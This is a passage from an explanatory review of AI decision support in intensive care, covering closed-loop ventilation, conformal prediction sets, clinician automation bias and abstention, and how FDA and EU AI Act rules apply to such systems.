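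A smaller trial gave a similar result. In *Effect of automated versus conventional ventilation on mechanical power of ventilation*, 96 patients received automatic and conventional ventilation in turn. Mechanical power, the energy the ventilator delivers to the lungs each minute, did not differ significantly, averaging 17.3 joules with automatic ventilation and 17.6 with conventional ventilation. According to *Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients*, it was lower with automatic ventilation only in patients who were not breathing for themselves.

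In ACTiVE, continuous automatic adjustment left mortality about the same, whereas off-policy evaluation estimates that survival would be nine percentage points higher under ConformalDQN than under physicians. The two comparisons involve different hospitals and periods, so ACTiVE doesn't refute the estimate, but it should make a gain that large seem less likely.

### Fast targets and slow ones

The main safety advantage of these devices is that they can detect a mistake quickly. In *Effect of Automated Oxygen Titration during Walking on Dyspnea and Endurance*, a trial in patients with chronic lung disease, an O2matic device adjusted the oxygen flow every second, based on the average saturation over the last 15 seconds. If the device lowers the flow too far, the reading falls and the device raises the flow again, usually before the patient comes to harm. A policy trained on 90-day survival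 would make only 18 decisions in 72 hours, and their result would be known three months later.

Clinicians also choose the target. In a trial of high-flow oxygen, *Closed-loop oxygen control improves oxygen therapy in acute hypoxemic respiratory failure patients*, the doctor picked one of four saturation ranges for each patient, and the device had separate emergency thresholds outside that range. INTELLiVENT has presets for injured lungs, brain injury and chronic lung disease, and staff can override them at any time. When it is reducing support to prepare a patient to breathe unaided, it restores the previous level if breathing stops or oxygen falls.

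The oxygen device has a hard limit on flow and an alarm, but in SAVE-O2 AI the alarm sounded only in the patient's room. The researchers therefore kept the hospital's sensor connected to central monitoring so staff could notice a failure and take over. These protections work without an estimate of how often the controller is wrong, because they respond to what is happening to the individual patient.

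A survival objective can't work this way, because no sensor measures a patient's chance of being alive in 90 days, and so no alarm can sound when a setting has lowered it. It does represent what patients care about, whereas ACTiVE shows that a device can meet its short-term targets and leave survival unchanged. In one sensible arrangement, a learned policy would suggest a target range a few times a day, a doctor would approve it, and a conventional device would maintain it within fixed limits. A bad suggestion could still do harm, but the limits would allow a narrower range of settings than an unrestricted choice among 343.

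### What regulators expect

*Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is final but not legally binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It covers devices that use a sensor reading to adjust a treatment automatically, and its examples include ventilators that change FiO2 or PEEP in response to oxygen saturation. The FDA recommends that manufacturers identify hazards from the patient, the device and its users, and show how they dealt with each.

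For patient hazards, manufacturers should describe how responses vary between patients and over time in the same patient, including the worst cases they can expect. They should also explain where the device departs from accepted care, for example by relying on one measurement when a clinician would examine the whole patient. Device hazards include inaccurate sensors, delays, lost communication and cyberattacks. The FDA warns that users may trust the machine too much, become less aware of the patient's condition and lose skills.

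These expectations are stricter than a marginal coverage guarantee because an average error rate across patients doesn't describe the worst cases or what the device will do when a sensor fails. The FDA gives no specific recommendations for machine learning in these devices and asks manufacturers to discuss their design and test plans with it in advance. Since February 2026, manufacturers must also follow a revised quality regulation based on the international standard ISO 13485.

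Approval isn't automatic even for a simple controller. The SAVE-O2 AI trial ran under an exemption for experimental devices, and the PRO100 had no FDA clearance for commercial use when CU Anschutz (2026), the university that led the trial, announced the results.

The guidance also discusses a fallback mode, which a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. A learned ventilator controller would need something similar for patients it can't assess. ConformalDQN's empty-set rule does the opposite by making all 343 settings available when none of them passes the filter.

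## What happens when a clinician acts on the bound?

Most developers of treatment policies intend a doctor to review each recommendation before it is carried out. The doctor can catch an error that an automatic controller would carry out, but only if the doctor understands what the stated error rate covers and still judges the patient independently.

### What "95% confident" seems to mean

For a set like ConformalDQN's, a 95% confidence figure describes how often, on average, such sets include the setting clinicians chose in the past, and doesn't measure safety. But if a screen lists three ventilator settings under the label "95% confident", a busy doctor will probably conclude that each has a 95% chance of being safe for this patient.

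In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare the mistake about averages to a common misreading of confidence intervals. They also cite applied papers that wrongly describe ordinary conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

Specialists' own explanations encourage the error. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains an example 95% set containing diseases B and D as a 95% probability that the patient has one of the two. The lung cancer study, *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, presents conformal sets as a way to convey how much confidence a prediction deserves for the individual patient, which marginal coverage can't provide.

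A truthful label for a ConformalDQN set would be longer:

> Lists made this way included the setting the clinician chose in about 85% of earlier four-hour periods. That figure is an average, and the rate may be much lower for patients like this one. It does not measure the chance that a setting is safe.

A hospital could print the 85% only after measuring coverage itself, because Eghbali and colleagues published no coverage results. It could also show how often clinicians chose the recommended setting for similar patients. In the earlier example this was about 4 in 100, and a doctor is more likely to double-check the recommendation after seeing that figure than after seeing "85%".

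Software can also check whether the data support a claim before displaying it. A method in *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tests whether the evidence supports a limit on severe errors and gives only descriptive figures if it doesn't. On medical images, the method certified a 5% limit for a COVID-19 dataset and a skin dataset, but it couldn't certify a 1% limit for any. Even for a single claim, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 independent severe cases with no errors.

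### How people use prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with 450 members of the public. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified emotions in online comments, or classified names in Wikipedia sentences. Some worked without help, some saw a model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set with about the same coverage as the three-answer list. Participants knew the coverage and could choose an answer outside the set.

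People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the fixed lists in all three tasks, and more accurate than with no help. The conformal sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers. Shorter sets seem to explain much of the benefit, because people did best when the set held a single answer. In a follow-up test on emotions, another 50 people saw sets from the same model that averaged 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, and their accuracy was 56.9% instead of 59.1%. Sets didn't consistently make people faster.

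The experiment is good evidence that people can use conformal sets, but in two of the three tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. People given sets also did worse than people without them on several kinds of object that the model recognised poorly.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) reports weaker results from another large online experiment. On easy images, people did no better with conformal sets than with the model's top answer or a fixed list, and sometimes did worse. Conformal sets helped somewhat with images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small.

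Doctors may also see sets that include implausible answers. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the labels that several experts gave each image of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

The accuracy gains don't transfer directly to ventilator settings. In image labeling, coverage is how often the set contains the correct label. A set built from clinicians' past choices has no correct answer to cover, so a doctor who picks from it more often is following past practice more closely, which may or may not be better for the patient. Doctors also know things about the patient that the model lacks, while the participants in these experiments mostly saw what the model saw.

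The findings about behaviour are more likely to carry over. People tend to choose from the list, short lists help more than long ones, and a weak model can lower human performance. ConformalDQN's lists, drawn from 343 settings, could be far longer than those in the experiments.

### Losing an answer that was right

Some systems require people to choose from the prediction set. This can raise average accuracy, but it also prevents a person from giving a correct answer that the set omits. When someone who would have been right alone is wrong with the system, *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm.

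They first assume that removing wrong answers from a set never causes a person to miss the right one. Harm then happens exactly when the person would have been right alone and the set leaves out the right answer:

$$H(\lambda) = P\big(\hat Y = Y \ \text{ and } \ Y \notin C_\lambda(X)\big)$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the person's unaided answer, $Y$ is the correct answer, and $\lambda$ controls the size of the set. Researchers can estimate this rate from unaided answers, without first exposing anyone to the system. They then use conformal risk control to find values of $\lambda$ that keep the average harm below a chosen limit.

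Nobody can verify the assumption, since the same person can't answer the same case for the first time twice. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also use a weaker assumption that experiments can test, which is that smaller sets containing the right answer don't reduce people's *average* accuracy. This gives only a range for the harm rate. Suppose people working alone get 77 of 100 cases right, and the set omits the right answer in 3 of those 77 but includes it in 20 of the 23 they get wrong. The harm rate is then between 3% and 23%.

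In tests on noisy photographs, Straitouri and colleagues found that every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. The most accurate systems exceeded a harm limit of 1%, so a hospital choosing by average accuracy alone would have picked one of them.

Requiring doctors to choose from ConformalDQN's set would block their own choice in up to 15% of windows on average. Researchers can't tell from the records how many of those choices were right, so they couldn't calculate how often blocking them would cause harm. This is a strong reason to let doctors choose outside the set.

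*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes another approach, in which the expert proposes a set of answers and an algorithm revises it. The method limits how often the algorithm may drop a correct answer that the expert included, and sets a target for how often it must add one that the expert missed.

The bound's guarantee depends on how experts behaved during calibration. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) points out that repeated advice changes people's behaviour, so calibration on old data no longer works. A ventilator system that gives advice every four hours would have this problem. Doctors' recorded choices would gradually reflect its advice, and a hospital that recalibrated on those choices could mistake the system's influence for evidence that its prediction sets are good.

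### Intensive-care doctors and bad advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors notice dangerous recommendations. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. For each of six sepsis patients, the doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses, saw a recommendation, and could then change the prescription. The researchers had invented all the recommendations, and two of the six that each doctor saw were unsafe because they were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

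Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The study's summary gives 92%, which also counts doctors who didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. When a nurse argued for an unsafe recommendation, two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted it.

These results show that a doctor is a useful but incomplete check. Suppose 1 in 20 recommendations is unsafe and doctors let 17% of those through. If errors are independent, about 14% of patients would receive at least one unsafe treatment over 18 decisions. Doctors in practice might do worse than those in the study, who had no time pressure and faced extreme errors, or better, because they could watch the patient's response.

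Explanations didn't seem to help. The screen showed four kinds, including how much higher the recommended dose's Q-value was than the alternatives' and which past patients had most influenced the recommendation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of 19 of the doctors. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect on attention to the explanations. Doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness also didn't match how much they looked at it, so a favourable survey is weak evidence that an explanation works.

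*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test of lists. In late 2025, 228 American critical-care physicians chose treatments for written cases based on real, complex sepsis patients. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one type of advice and withheld it for one case. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating.

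| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did not do significantly better or worse with any type of advice than with no advice. Those who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, even though the single recommendations were usually poor. They often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as the same fluids with a different use of vasopressors, and did this more when the recommendation was bad.

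When given a list of options to consider, physicians chose one of the listed treatments 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without advice. They followed good and bad lists to a similar extent, and several complained about lists with conflicting options. These results count against the idea that a list automatically makes physicians think more independently.

The lists weren't conformal sets, and physicians saw no coverage rate, so a well-calibrated list might do better. The model grouped the 100 most similar patient records into 12 treatments and ranked the treatments by death rate. Each treatment had only about eight records on average, so some may have looked best by chance, like the large breaths in the Q-learning example.

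The study also used importance sampling to compare the model with clinicians in 6,928 patients, and the model performed significantly better. A hospital relying on this result would not have expected the model's advice to be worse than unaided physicians' choices in complex cases. The expert ratings are also an imperfect standard, because experts may favour treatments that other doctors would choose.

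*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that doctors do more than accept or reject advice. In the study, 24 intensive-care clinicians used an interface that gave sepsis recommendations. They ignored some recommendations and relied on others, but they also considered advice alongside their own view or followed only part of it, according to HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs*. Coverage applies to the list before a clinician adapts it, so it can't predict the quality of the final decision.

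*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is the protocol for a similar test, a "Clinician Turing Test" of AVA, an AI ventilator assistant. If clinicians couldn't tell AVA's advice from a colleague's, that would show only that the advice is plausible, as the physicians' ratings did for Delphi.

### When the system gives no advice

A system can also withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention or selective prediction. Evaluations usually assume that doctors then decide as they would without the system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

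The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which can occur together. They first worked without AI. Then some saw all of a model's predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. The table covers only the conditions on which the model was likely to mislead.

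| Measure | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the original level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Others may have focused on the conditions for which the model showed a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had, though the two groups also differed in age and training.

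The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and about 89% of those withheld were wrong. In clinical use the diagnosis isn't known yet, so a system would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

COMPOSER is a deployed sepsis alert developed at the University of California San Diego. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021) describes how it uses conformal prediction to compare a patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data resemble neither group closely enough, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. This is meant to reduce false alarms and keep staff from relying on scores for unfamiliar patients. The conformal step doesn't limit how often COMPOSER misses sepsis.

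*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a sepsis prediction model in two emergency departments. When the predicted risk was high, nurses saw an alert in the patient's record. The study covered 6,217 adults with sepsis over the 705 days before the alert began and the 145 days after. Hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend, a relative reduction of 17%, and the share of patients who received the recommended package of early sepsis care rose by 5 percentage points.

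The COMPOSER study is better evidence than any ventilator policy has, because staff used the system and researchers measured deaths. But the hospital didn't randomise patients, so other changes between 2021 and 2023 could explain part of the difference. The 95% interval for the reduction in mortality ran from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The study tested the whole alert, so we can't tell from it how much abstention contributed. The team has since added a language model that reads clinical notes when COMPOSER's score is uncertain, which may leave staff with fewer unresolved cases.

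In its original tests, COMPOSER abstained less often on average for patients with sepsis, labelling about 8% of their time windows as indeterminate, compared with about 20% for other patients. An abstaining system could still be least available to the patients who need help most, so a hospital should check abstention rates by severity and by time since arrival. Missing measurements can also make a patient look unfamiliar to the system.

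For treatment advice, complexity may matter more than severity. In the importance-sampling comparison by Sivaraman and colleagues, the model's estimated advantage over clinicians was 2.37 for patients with severe organ failure, close to the overall 2.97. It was −2.98 for patients with abnormal results in many body systems, though that estimate was too uncertain to conclude that the model did worse than clinicians. An ideal system would often withhold advice for such patients, leaving their doctors to decide alone in the kind of case where unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment less than half the time.

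Hospitals need a plan for who takes over when the system gives no recommendation. In a simulation by Festor and colleagues, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. The system could then automatically call a senior doctor, as long as one is available at night. The screen should also give the reason, such as "too few similar patients", and state that the lack of advice doesn't mean the current treatment is right.

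### Should doctors see a list of acceptable settings?

A list has advantages over a single recommendation. It can include several ventilator settings that may be reasonable for the same patient, and the doctor can choose among them using information the model lacks. Clinicians already disagree a great deal. In the sepsis experiment, unaided physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same case.

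A list based on clinicians' past choices could also be useful as information about colleagues' practice. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied eight kinds of AI information, including what other clinicians had done, with six intensive-care teams and 25 physicians. The information's value depended on whether it fitted the decision and added to what the clinicians already knew. A display should present the listed choices only as what colleagues often did, which is a much weaker claim than calling them acceptable.

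The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it. The sepsis experiment found signs of it with lists as well as with single recommendations. Showing the list only after the doctor has entered a choice might help. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made a diagnosis first and then saw an AI's suggestion corrected 35% to 47% of their initial errors. They also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, so this order might reduce the danger but would not remove it.

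If the system warns clinicians whenever their choice is outside the list, alarm fatigue becomes a problem. A unit with 20 ventilated patients has 120 four-hour windows a day. With exactly 85% coverage, clinicians would trigger 18 warnings a day even if every choice were sound, and they would soon learn to dismiss them. Raising coverage to 99% would cut this to about one a day, but the longer lists would also let more real mistakes pass without a warning. An alert for settings known to be dangerous, such as very large breaths, would be easier to justify than an alert for unusual ones.

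Lists can also make it less clear who is responsible for harm. idw's *Intensivmedizin*, a German science news item from October 2026, announced REACT, a project to give intensive-care staff real-time recommendations while doctors keep clinical responsibility. But *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 analysis that uses the AI Clinician as its example, argues that clinicians control and understand such systems too little to bear all the moral responsibility for harm, and that developers and safety engineers should share it.

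This argument is persuasive for conformal sets because the developer chooses α, the calibration patients and what the set covers, and a doctor at the bedside can't check any of these. A label such as "95% confident" would make the doctor answerable for a misunderstanding that the developer could have prevented.

### US and EU rules

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must support a health professional's decision using medical information, and it must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the advice.

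The FDA finalised its guidance on applying these conditions in September 2022 and revised it in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, a list of options could qualify for the exemption, but a single specific recommendation generally could not. The revised version relaxes this when only one option is clinically appropriate. That will rarely be true of ventilator settings, so developers have a legal reason to prefer lists, even though the single recommendation did best in the sepsis experiment.

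A learned ventilator adviser would probably count as a device in either format. Doctors can't easily review how a neural network computed its Q-values, especially when a decision is urgent.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Software that advises on life support would need one. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 August 2028.

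Instructions alone may not satisfy Article 14. Clinicians in the abstention study could not continue until they confirmed that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was free of the condition, but they still missed more treatments than they had without AI. To show that doctors interpret a conformal set correctly, a developer would need to test the actual display on doctors and measure what they prescribe.
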